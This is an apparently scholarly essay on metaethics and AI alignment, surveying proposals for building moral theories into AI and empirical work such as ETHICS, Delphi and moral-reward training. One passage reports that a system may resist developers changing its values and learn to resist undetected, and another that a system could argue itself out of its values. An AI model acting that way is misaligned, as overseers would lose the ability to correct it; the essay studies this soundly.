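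Railton also hopes that ethical sensitivity is so closely tied to general intelligence that a machine couldn't easily lose one and keep the other. He cites research in which psychopaths had trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing what would go badly for them. He concedes that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but he thinks they exploit communities they couldn't build. That may be true, but a community can cooperate well and still exploit outsiders, as the two petrol stations did.

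### Looking for morality inside a model

Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes to look for moral distinctions inside AI models. A language model stores what it has learned as patterns of numbers. Researchers can sometimes find the pattern for a concept such as honesty, strengthen it, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Waldner treats metaethical positions as predictions about what they would find:

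- If realism is right, models with different designs and sizes should develop the same basic moral dimensions.
- If relativism is right, moral patterns should form clusters that match cultures or contexts.
- If constructivism is right, rules that emerge from simulated institutions should hold up better in new situations than rules somebody wrote by hand.

Another prediction, based on virtue ethics, is that a model with strengthened traits such as honesty and courage will be more reliable in unfamiliar situations than one guided by a utility score. Waldner would trust a moral pattern only if two independent methods found it and changing it altered the model's behaviour as expected. This research agenda has not yet produced results.

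The predictions are testable, but testing them wouldn't do much to show whether the philosophical views are true. Models that learned from the same internet probably share a stable representation of dragons too, even though dragons don't exist. Waldner doesn't need the patterns to match moral truths, and describes the goal as "not metaphysical uniqueness but operational leverage". A pattern that helps people inspect and restrain a model would be useful even if all moral claims were false.

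But developers would have to make a moral choice to use it. In Waldner's scheme, one function places each action in a "moral space", given the situation and its social setting. A second function scores that position, and the action counts as ethical only if its score is above a threshold, τ. Suppose advising a mother to give her son two light swats scores 0.4. The advice passes if τ is 0.3 and fails if τ is 0.5. Researchers could measure how often each threshold prevents advice they already consider bad, but they couldn't learn from the model which advice is bad.

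### Ethics as an engineering requirement

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, wants science to establish what is right. He argues that nobody can align AI with anything by technical means unless they adopt a naturalistic theory of ethics. His reason is that engineers define success in scientific terms, so if ethics isn't a science, they can't say they have succeeded.

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Leventov considers the instruction to make people happy. To carry it out as we intend, a machine would have to share our views about what happiness is, how to tell who is happy, and which ways of making people happy are acceptable. It would also have to share our views on whether it matters if other animals become unhappy in the process, and whether it would be better to merge people with machines. Leventov thinks that if humans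 and AI systems used the same science and methods of reasoning, including ethical reasoning, they should in principle arrive at the same plans.

A reader replied that two identical machines would still compete if there were only enough resources for one, and Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat. Joan and Pete could agree on every fact about the ditch and still each want the other to clear it. They would also need to agree on whose interests count and by how much.

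A simpler problem with the argument from engineering is that engineers need a specification they can test, but they don't need scientific evidence that it's a good one. A builder can test whether a bridge carries 40 tonnes without proving that it should. Developers could similarly test how well a chatbot follows Quaker teaching without proving that the teaching is right.

Leventov thinks that no written code would be enough, because codes contain gaps and contradictions that a malicious user could exploit. For example, if the law banned experiments on simulated brains above a certain size, someone could simulate a brain just below the limit. He is right about the loopholes, but closing them doesn't make a theory true, since even a bad rule like "always obey the king" has fewer loopholes than most legal codes.

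Leventov expects advanced AI to work out much of the correct ethical theory, and people to check it as they check other science. One of his designs, which he calls an "exemplary actor", is a language model that receives a list of approved textbooks on subjects including epistemology and ethics. A committee could choose a physics textbook more easily than an ethics textbook, because most ethics textbooks set out several rival theories. The committee would have to choose between those theories or let the model do it. Leventov also says that science can't settle whether to adopt ethical naturalism, so his proposal needs both a successful science of ethics and a philosophical argument that such a science is possible.

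### Machines that might discover ethics

Michele Campolo, another writer on AI alignment, has suggested an experiment that might help with that argument. Researchers would build an AI that works like a scientist, without human emotions, and let it study the world. Then they would look for moral statements in what it had learned. If they found something like "pain is bad", this would support the view that we can know moral facts in the same way as scientific ones. If they found nothing moral, or only a record of what people prefer, that view would lose credibility. Researchers could also change the design and run the experiment again, which they can't do with historical events.

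The results would be hard to interpret. An AI that had read human books might have copied its moral statements from them. One that had only watched people could predict their behaviour by noting that they avoid pain, and believing that pain is bad wouldn't improve its predictions. Harman made the same point about the boys and the cat. A negative result wouldn't trouble non-naturalists, since they never expected anyone to find moral facts by observation.

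Campolo has since proposed a procedure for language models. Developers would keep moral philosophy and politics out of the training data as far as possible, and teach the model to reason on other kinds of problems. They would then ask it to argue for and against the view that some things matter, reach a conclusion, and suggest how to change itself to act on that conclusion. If the suggestion seemed sensible, they would make the change and repeat the process. Campolo hopes that a model that had worked out for itself why cruelty is wrong would be harder to misuse, and that its ethics would improve along with its reasoning.

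This approach assumes that good reasoning leads to moral truth and that a machine which knew the truth would act on it. Street would deny the first assumption, because she thinks a perfectly consistent Caligula could reason his way to torture. Railton's theory casts doubt on the second, since it allows that a rational person might have no reason to do what is right. The developers would also need their own moral standard to judge whether the model's suggestion was sensible.

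### Values found across civilisations

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would base AI constitutions on moral claims that people already accept. Each constitution would begin with a few values found in many civilisations, such as kindness, honesty and protection of the helpless, and rules of behaviour would be derived from them. The main source is *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which C. S. Lewis collected moral sayings from Egyptian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse and other traditions. The proposal adds Islamic sayings. It is only an outline, and its author, who was finishing law school, hoped that someone else would write the paper.

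The paper draws a lesson from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on which eight states abstained in 1948. Saudi Arabia, for example, objected to the provisions on religious freedom and equality in marriage, but not to justice. A constitution that began with justice and mercy might therefore be harder for a government to reject as foreign, which would be a political advantage. Surveys like Curry's could show how widely people share each value.

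But the author also wants AI systems to treat these values as facts, true regardless of who accepts them. That is moral realism, which the author declines to argue for. Agreement between civilisations isn't enough to establish it, because evolution could have given them all the same tendencies. Lewis himself wrote that he wasn't trying to prove the values valid by common consent. The author accepts that "kindness is good" doesn't settle whether assisted suicide should be legal. People on both sides of that debate appeal to kindness, so developers who began with it would still have to decide how a chatbot should answer a dying patient who asked for help.

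## Objections to giving AI any single ethical theory

Even if developers found a theory that settled how a chatbot should answer a dying patient, they would still have to decide whether to build it into every copy. The theory might be false, or true but unacceptable to many of the people it would affect. It might be too vague to program, or its evidence might come from prejudiced people. A sufficiently clever system might also find arguments for rejecting the theory.

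### If the theory is false

No ethical theory has a record that justifies much confidence. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that each of the major Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves much undecided. A doctor who acts on a false theory harms only her own patients, and colleagues with other views may stop her, but a chatbot that acts on one gives the same bad advice to everyone who asks. If the chatbot also teaches children and helps draft laws, few people may soon be left who think differently enough to notice the mistake.

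Developers can reply that any set of values might be wrong, and that software is easier to correct than people. A company can retrain a chatbot in weeks, whereas abolitionists needed decades to turn the British public against the slave trade.

Developers can correct a mistaken ethical theory later if the system lets people retrain it, but Dale and Saad note that many values give a system a reason to preserve them. A machine whose only goal is to maximise happiness can work out that there will be less happiness if its developers change that goal. Punishing it for resisting might only teach it to resist without being detected. So a developer who relies on later correction should also make the system accept correction when its theory recommends otherwise, and the system would then no longer be following a single theory.

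### If the theory is true but people reject it

Gabriel doesn't think the task is to find the true moral theory and put it into machines. He follows Rawls, who held that people who reason well will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who discovered the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that theory into AI would then impose one group's values on the others, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

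A defender of evidence-based ethics might answer that chatbots tell people vaccines are safe even if those people disagree, and that a moral theory with equally good evidence should be treated the same way. This reply is reasonable when a chatbot only gives advice, since people can ignore it. It is less convincing when a system decides who gets a council flat, because the people it turns down have to live with the decision. Dale and Saad likewise suggest that the right target depends on what a system can do. An assistant that can affect only its owner might follow its owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on any one person's wishes.

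Gabriel and Geoff Keeling extend this argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", for giving too little guidance when several parties are involved. Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to negotiate with a tenant. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle what the system owes the tenant, who never chose to deal with it. Gabriel and Keeling think developers must be able to justify a system to everyone it affects, including people with different values, so they propose aligning it with principles that come from a fair process.

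Fairness is a moral idea too, and people disagree about it. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and he denies that majority support makes an oppressive practice acceptable. A man who thinks women should obey their husbands would reject that starting point. But Gabriel's approach requires much less agreement than a complete ethical theory would. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both accept that everyone's claims count while still disagreeing about contraception.

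### If the theory is too vague

John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, objects in *Law Informs Code* (2023) that scholars and companies want to embed "ethics" in AI without a clear way to decide what it is or who gets a say. Nobody can list in advance what a system should do in every situation, and its training covers only a small sample of them. A general theory may not fill the gaps. For example, the principle that we should treat people as ends in themselves doesn't settle whether a chatbot may tell a widow that her husband felt no pain.

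Nay would align AI with democratically endorsed law. AI developers can't foresee every situation their systems will face, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every dispute. Lawyers deal with this partly by using broad standards, such as a trustee's duty to act in a beneficiary's interests, which courts clarify by applying them to new cases. Nay admits that law partly reflects who has held power, but he considers it a more legitimate source of a society's values than surveys, people's labels for "ethical" situations or the beliefs of AI developers.

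But law has gaps too. It seldom forbids lying to comfort a widow, and a parent who smacks a child may be breaking the law in Scotland but not in England. Under US law in 1850, a chatbot that based its morality entirely on law would have had to return escaped slaves.

Other researchers think they can make moral principles exact. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write principles in formal logic and derive from each a "test proposition" about a proposed action. The action is ethical only if the proposition is true, and whether it is true is a question of fact. For example, one principle rules out any plan that would defeat its own purpose if everyone with the same reason adopted it. Suppose a delivery robot plans to park in an ambulance bay whenever it is in a hurry. The test proposition is that the robot would still save time if every hurried driver parked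 there. Traffic data can show that this is false, so the robot must park elsewhere.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, says one reason deontology looks like an attractive target is that it is relatively tractable technically. But an exact rule isn't always a good one. The robot would pass the same test if it parked in the bay only on Tuesdays at 3.07 p.m., when hardly anyone else wanted it, even though an ambulance might still need the space.

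Vagueness in an ethical theory is less of an obstacle than it was, because language models can apply words like "kind" without a formal definition. But when the theory leaves a case open, the model's answer depends on something else in its training. A company that had promised to follow the theory couldn't cite it to justify that answer.

### If the evidence comes from flawed people

A system can learn what people value by watching or asking them, but Kim and colleagues warn that this doesn't justify the values. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, learned from people on Twitter, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones. Better teachers would help, but most people have prejudices they don't notice, and experiments have found that irrelevant details sway professional ethicists too. One could add the premise that machines ought to have our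 values no matter what, but Kim and colleagues point out that this premise would also need a justification.

The risk is greater if designers assume that the system is detecting moral facts. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) compares an AI adviser based on naturalist realism to a "moral microscope" that would reveal truths people can't see unaided. If the adviser recommended giving a liver to a different patient from the one the doctors would have chosen, they would have no obvious way to tell whether it had made a discovery or malfunctioned, because there is no agreed way to check moral discoveries.

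In a well-known experiment, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. But when the first programme was described as letting 400 people die, most preferred the gamble, although the programmes were the same. A system that treated both sets of answers as observations of moral fact would have to find a moral difference between saving 200 of the 600 and letting the other 400 die.

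Developers can catch that error because the answers contradict each other, but a consistent prejudice is harder to detect. If people always gave less weight to the deaths of foreigners, however the researchers worded the question, their answers would contain no contradiction for the system to correct.

Designers who reject moral realism face problems too. Klincewicz and Frank compare an anti-realist adviser to an automated food critic, whose opinions may be sophisticated but are still a matter of taste. The adviser's designers don't claim that it has special access to moral truth, so it is unclear why a hospital should consult it. Shang Lu notes in *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) that biases are a problem for both designs, since a realist system may record them as facts and an anti-realist one may preserve them as attitudes.

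Kim and colleagues' best reply is their hybrid method, in which a machine learns facts from data, including facts about what people prefer, but takes its ethical principles from moral philosophy. This would stop a system from inferring that racism is right because it is common. The principles still need a defence, though, and philosophers usually defend them by relying on moral judgements, which may also be biased.

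### If the system argues itself out of the theory

Street's evolutionary debunking argument against trusting our moral judgements might also persuade an AI system to distrust its own. The system could learn that its values came from people whose own values evolved for reasons other than being true.

Developers have several options, and Dale and Saad find problems with them all:

- They could remove evolutionary debunking arguments from the training data. But the premises are scattered through biology and philosophy, and a capable system with internet access would find them anyway.
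- They could train the system to ignore such arguments, which probably wouldn't work for long on a system that reasons well.
- They could train it to accept good debunking arguments and reject bad ones. It might then learn the wrong lesson. After accepting that tribal instincts explain our disregard for animals, it might decide that they also explain our attachment to friends and family, and discard that too.

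A system might even go looking for arguments that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

This objection is especially awkward for an evidence-based ethics. Developers who teach a system to hold its values because of the evidence also teach it to give up those values when the evidence seems to turn against them. A scientist should give up a theory about comets in that situation, but a machine that gave up the rule against killing could do irreparable harm before anyone found the flaw in its reasoning.

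Dale and Saad answer that systems should err towards changing their values too little, because accepting a bad debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while accepting a good one won't make a dangerous system safe. They would also have systems ask a human overseer before taking any high-stakes action. Their approach seems sensible, although a system built in 1800 to resist new moral arguments might have resisted the case against slavery. Another answer is that a system can keep its values without believing that evidence supports them, just as most people who read Street's debunking argument still love their children.

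### Weighing several theories

Developers who don't know which moral theory is correct could have a system take several into account. One proposal is to treat this moral uncertainty like uncertainty about ordinary facts. A driver who isn't sure whether a road is icy considers both how likely ice is and how bad a crash would be. A system could likewise consider how likely each theory is to be correct and how much is at stake if it is.

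Suppose a system has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in theory X and 0.4 in theory Y. X gives some act a score of +10, Y gives it −k, and both give doing nothing a score of 0. The expected value of the act is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × k = 6 − 0.4k.

The act scores above zero only if k is below 15. If k is 5, it scores +4 and the system should go ahead. If k is 50, it scores −14 and the system should do nothing.

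Evidence might change the credences. If a debunking argument reduced the credence in X to 0.5, for example, the threshold for k would fall from 15 to 10. But evidence doesn't determine k. Multiplying all of Y's scores by ten changes none of its recommendations, so Y's supporters have no reason of their own to prefer one scale to the other. Even if psychologists can measure how much pain the act causes, they can't measure how a broken promise on Y's scale compares with a unit of happiness on X's.

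One solution is to rescale the theories so that the best and worst options are equally far apart on each. With only these two options, the act scores +1 on X and −1 on Y, so its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and the system goes ahead whatever the value of k. Rescaling removes the need to know k by ignoring how much is at stake, so Y counts against the act by the same amount whether its supporters consider the act murder or bad manners.

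Keeping the stakes has the opposite danger. In Hartman's theory, a person has infinite value. If the system gave that theory a credence of one in a million and accepted its infinite values, they would outweigh every finite score from the other theories.

Dale and Saad describe two ways to avoid the comparison. One, called My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. The system would then follow X even if it found X only slightly more credible than Y and Y's supporters thought the act X recommends was monstrous. The other is to say that people should do what is actually right, whatever their evidence suggests. This may be true, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know what is right.

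Each of these methods is itself a view about what a system ought to do. The rule to maximise expected value looks a lot like consequentialism, because it lets a large enough gain according to one theory outweigh a wrong according to another. Someone who thinks we must never kill an innocent person, whatever the gain, may refuse to express that view as a finite value, −k. Developers could also give the system credences in several methods, but they would then need another method to combine them.

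### Parliaments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that we imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to our credence in it. In the example, X would have 60 of 100 delegates and Y would have 40. The delegates negotiate, so Y's delegates might vote with X's on taxation in return for X's votes on eating meat. Nobody has to know k, because each delegate compares issues only by the standards of one theory.

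If a majority always won in a moral parliament, delegates for a theory with most of the seats would have no need to negotiate. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates believe, falsely, that a motion with 60% of the votes has only a 60% chance of passing. This gives the larger party a reason to compromise, but someone still has to decide which theories get seats, what the delegates may trade and what happens if they can't agree. Gabriel adds that weighing theories by credence doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy. People with different credences would have to live with the decisions of a parliament they wouldn't have chosen.

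Dale and Saad propose a parliament of actual AI systems with different training or instructions, which could act only with a high level of agreement. An argument that corrupted one member might not sway the others, and disagreement would usually prevent action. As a simple test, they suggest having three copies of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in common-sense morality. The researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If even one voted no, the parliament would pass the test.

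A parliament of AI models that does nothing when its members disagree is more a safety device than a way to find out what is right. Members that are copies of one model might share a flaw despite their different roles, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that doing nothing in a disagreement would work badly when driving on a motorway. The preference for inaction is also a moral choice. It suits a vote on killing someone, but if two members wanted to warn a town about a flood and one didn't, the town would get no warning.

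### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which leaves the choice of values to an idealised version of humanity. A powerful AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The idea resembles Railton's account of what is good for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, but Yudkowsky applied it to everyone, and to moral views as well as to what is good for a person.

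The proposal deals well with some errors. People who support a policy because of a false belief about its effects would support a better one if that belief were corrected, and an AI that followed their improved wishes wouldn't preserve the prejudices of its time merely because they were common.

But the developers have to decide what counts as an improvement. People might end up with different values if they learned about animal suffering before economics, or studied each subject with friends instead of alone. Developers also have to decide whose wishes count. Dale and Saad point out that a debunking argument could affect this choice, for instance by showing that we exclude digital minds only because our ancestors never had to cooperate with any.

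Forethought's doubts about convergence also apply to coherent extrapolated volition. If people's improved wishes conflict on most questions, the AI will have little to act on. Even if they agree, a moral realist can still ask whether what everyone would want is right. Although coherent extrapolated volition doesn't assume that utilitarianism or any other familiar theory is true, it does assume that an AI should defer to what people would want after a certain kind of reflection, which is itself a theory about who should have authority over AI.

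### Principles that different people can accept

Gabriel looks for agreement among people as they are now. People can support the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person defends human rights because she thinks life is sacred, another because rights protect people from the state, and a third because rights reduce suffering. They can agree without giving up their own theories. Gabriel finds support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

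People agree most about what not to do. Most accept that nobody should torture prisoners, but fewer accept that everyone has a right to housing or health care. An AI system that followed only the widely accepted prohibitions would have little guidance about which goals to pursue. Both sides of the assisted suicide debate can also appeal to human rights, just as they can to kindness.

Codes of AI ethics have the same weakness. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 of them that found that they converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the meaning of those principles varied from code to code. Some people think fairness requires only that a system be free of bias, for example, and others that its benefits go to those who need them. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were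 underrepresented.

People could instead vote on AI values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) examines the reasons for letting the people affected decide rather than deferring to experts in ethics. Voting is open and familiar, but it can let a majority treat minorities badly. If Ann, Bill and Carla voted on where to send the lorries, Ann and Bill could send them all down Carla's street.

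Contractualists would ask what all three could accept. Resource-rational contractualism, a recent version of this view, holds that people use shortcuts such as rules because they often can't work out what everyone would agree to. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a modified version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI and help systems apply them efficiently. Impartiality would stop Ann and Bill from favouring their own streets. But Harsanyi and Rawls showed that two impartial people can still disagree about whether to aim for the highest average welfare or protect the worst-off.

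A system could instead accept several basic values without reducing them to one. Lu reports that most current language models describe their own outlook roughly this way, though he attributes this to their training and doesn't think they have real moral views. He also lists drawbacks of this pluralism. There may be no common measure for weighing dignity against welfare, a system with no order of priority may be unable to act in an emergency, and a compromise may weaken what should have been a firm limit. Even without a master theory, a pluralist system needs some way to determine which value gives way when its values conflict.

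### Theories as shortcuts

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) suggest that the traditional ethical theories don't compete in the way philosophers suppose. Anyone making a moral decision has limited time and brainpower, which they can use to consider more people and relationships (breadth) or to follow the consequences further into the future (depth). In this account, utilitarians favour breadth, contractualists examine a few people's objections in depth, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits when there is no time to calculate.

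In their simplest model, an agent with a budget B can afford a breadth b and a depth H only if

αb + βbH^p ≤ B,

where α, β and p set how quickly the costs grow. If all three are 1 and the budget is 120, an agent that keeps track of 10 people and relationships can look 11 steps ahead, but one that keeps track of 40 can look only 2 steps ahead.

The main example is a small online network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two groups. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Looking two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.088 against −0.297) because it quickly stops extreme views from spreading. But the connector resents it, and the resentment slowly reaches everyone. Over the long run, sanctioning only the extremists scores better (−0.634 against −0.955). Two moderators with the same values could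 therefore disagree because one looked further ahead.

This explains some disagreements well, and it gives developers a good reason to let a system use quick rules in traffic and longer reasoning when advising a government. But Kanwal and colleagues measure every strategy against a fixed "ground-truth" value, which adds up welfare across people and their relationships and over time. They say they aren't arguing for any particular values, but this sum makes a single theory the standard for judging all the others. Suppose it adds only Ann's, Bill's and Carla's well-being, which favours sending every lorry down Carla's street by 21 to 18. A contractualist who protects the worst-off person will spread the lorries out even with unlimited time to think, and the model will record a loss of 3. She spreads them out because she rejects the sum, not because she has taken a shortcut or miscalculated.

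### Written principles

Developers have mostly preferred written principles that don't depend on any one theory. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to treat moral questions as open, with the care it would bring to an unsettled question in science, and to spread its confidence over several views. Anthropic also wants Claude to keep to basic values that most people share, and to treat a persuasive argument for violating them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is close to Dale and Saad's advice about debunking arguments. A few prohibitions, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons, hold regardless of the argument. For now, Anthropic also gives human oversight priority over Claude's other ethical judgements.

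OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI wants the model by default to present the main views on contested moral questions fairly, but to say plainly that serious human rights violations are wrong.

Companies can revise an AI's written constitution, and people with different ethical theories can accept much of what it contains. But it still includes moral choices that someone might reject, such as putting oversight first or treating a question as contested. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that where people reasonably disagree, written constitutions, crowdsourced values and training on human feedback all fail to give a system's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

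Written principles also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators, the people who choose the better of two answers for training, to judges interpreting a vague law. An annotator who prioritizes reducing a patient's anxiety may prefer a gentle answer about a diagnosis, while one who prioritizes accuracy may prefer a blunt one, and both can say they followed the principles. The paper describes this discretion as excessive and largely unexamined, and proposes ways to measure it. If a company doesn't rank its principles, its annotators will do so each time they choose an answer, and different annotators may rank them differently.

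## What happened when moral theories and principles were put into AI systems

Researchers were collecting moral judgements from paid annotators before Anthropic wrote its first constitution. At first they wanted to know whether language models could predict these judgements. Later they trained models to follow particular theories or principles and checked whether what the models learned applied to new situations.

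### Learning from the crowd

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. Online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them. In one deontology example, a teacher should give students feedback but needn't cook them dinner. Other workers relabelled the examples, and the researchers threw out those that caused disagreement. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

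ETHICS therefore contained easy cases by design, and a model could do well on it but be no help with hard ones. The utilitarian section also tested only part of what utilitarian reasoning requires. Workers ranked pairs of events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. For example, a first date on which your mother insists that you text her is more pleasant than one on which she comes along. A utilitarian also has to add up the effects on everyone else.

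For this part, models learned to give each event a number, *U*, so that the more pleasant event got the higher number. In training, the model's probability that event 1 is more pleasant than event 2 was

1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂)).

One model scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. This formula converts the difference of 1.9 into 87% confidence that the half-full cup was better. The model also rated winning $100,000 as better than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as better than being in a severe car accident. The best model of the time averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one, where guessing would have scored 24%.

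The common-sense examples from ETHICS then became part of the training data for Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training data as 1.7 million "descriptive judgments" about everyday situations, all from crowdworkers. Delphi took some account of context, calling it bad to ignore a phone call from your boss, but justifiable if you are in a meeting. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* also reports that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

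The public soon found worse failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers out of Delphi, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also answered that spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. These failures are compatible with 90% accuracy, since visitors were looking for questions unlike those in the training data. Approving of genocide also lowers average accuracy no more than a mistake about phone manners does.

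*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a perfectly trained Delphi could only reproduce the views of the people who supplied its data, as a poll does. Delphi's developers had themselves called its judgements descriptive, but presenting them as verdicts on a website named after an oracle encourages people to read them as advice.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) asks which moral theory Delphi's answers fit best. To find out, researchers need cases where the theories conflict, such as killing one person to save four. Delphi's rating of killing four people as worse than killing one doesn't help, because utilitarians and deontologists would both agree with it. By the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version of their Delphi paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, millions of people were using chatbots to help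 them make decisions, and the chatbots were giving moral advice whether or not their developers had intended it.

### Whether a test can measure ethics

AI researchers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

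Their main argument is that a benchmark needs correct answers. A photograph of a zebra has a correct label, but for a moral question researchers can supply only what some group of people said, such as the Moral Machine players' choices about car crashes. A high score shows that a system agrees with those people. It measures ethics only if there are moral facts and those people know them, and many philosophers deny that moral facts exist. Dilemmas are especially unsuitable because philosophers invent them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, and don't supply a right answer.

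In the journal version, published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni answer the objection that a system might learn to recognise wrong acts even if nothing is really wrong, just as a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses although unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures of unicorns are real, so a label can match them or fail to. A moral label could match a social convention in the same way, but researchers who say they are testing ethics usually mean to test more than conformity to convention.

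LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that benchmarks would fail even if there were moral facts, because no set of test cases can cover the endless rare situations in the world. A system that acts in the world may hurt someone when it meets an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program may only lose a game. They also worry that a carmaker could advertise its cars as more ethical than a competitor's because they scored well against a survey.

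The argument about correct answers is right about what a score means. The argument about rare situations is weaker, since a driving test is informative even though it doesn't cover every road. A benchmark can also show that a system is bad without settling any metaethical question. Anyone who condemns genocide, whether a realist or an expressivist, can count Delphi's answers about it as failures. So moral tests are better at ruling systems out than at certifying them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully selected scenarios.

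LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about a system's values than its ethics, because then we have to ask whose values they are. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues propose another way to proceed without already knowing the right moral answers. Researchers would write both moral principles and people's intuitions as algorithms, then adjust them until they fit each other, which is a computational version of reflective equilibrium. The proposal follows the example of David Marr, who explained vision as a series of computations precise enough to program into a machine, and so helped both psychologists and engineers.

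Their main example is kidney donation. An algorithm could start by maximising the number of transplants, but several ways of matching donors to patients might achieve the same maximum. Researchers could survey the public about how to break the tie. Suppose they then give priority to patients in better general health. They run the algorithm on patient records and find that poorer patients lose out, because they more often have other illnesses. So the researchers revise the principle and test it again.

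A programmer can't leave a principle vague, and a trial run can reveal effects that nobody foresaw. The records show that poorer patients get fewer kidneys, but someone still has to judge whether this is unfair or an acceptable result of giving kidneys to people who will live longer with them. The comparison with vision is also limited, because we can't check a moral judgment as directly as we can walk over and see whether a program mistook a shadow for a step.

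### Rewards taken from a theory

Some researchers don't collect moral judgements at all and instead reward a model for following a theory. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that Joan and Pete play over their ditch. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation. In separate runs, the researchers rewarded the model for its own points, for the two players' combined points, or for keeping the rule "do not defect against an opponent who cooperated last time". These are the rewards after a round in which the opponent cooperated:

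| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's own points | Utilitarian reward | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −3 |

If the opponent defected last time, the rule-based reward is 0 whatever the model does.

The model learned what each reward encouraged. Against an opponent who played tit-for-tat, it learned to defect when rewarded for its own points and to cooperate when rewarded for both players' total. With the rule-based reward, it followed the rule nearly 100% of the time. Models first trained to play selfishly partly unlearned that behavior when the researchers switched to a moral reward.

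Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other games. The model trained on the rule almost always kept it. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where defecting would have produced a larger total. The table suggests why. In the training game, cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" lead to the same move in every round, and the model could not learn the difference from its training.

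*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists transparency and low cost among the strengths of such rewards, and simplicity and inflexibility among their weaknesses. Still, *Pedagogical Games* reports that models trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. This happened only after public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, not after two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the game's difficulty suited the model.

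Other results are less encouraging. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a reward for collective success and tested on a public goods game that wasn't part of its training. At training step 100, it contributed 81% of what it had. By step 150 this had fallen to 31%, and it later recovered only to about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, as Curry might have predicted. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) likewise finds that language-model agents often fail to behave morally in such games when doing so lowers their payoff, even if the prompt frames the game in explicitly moral terms.

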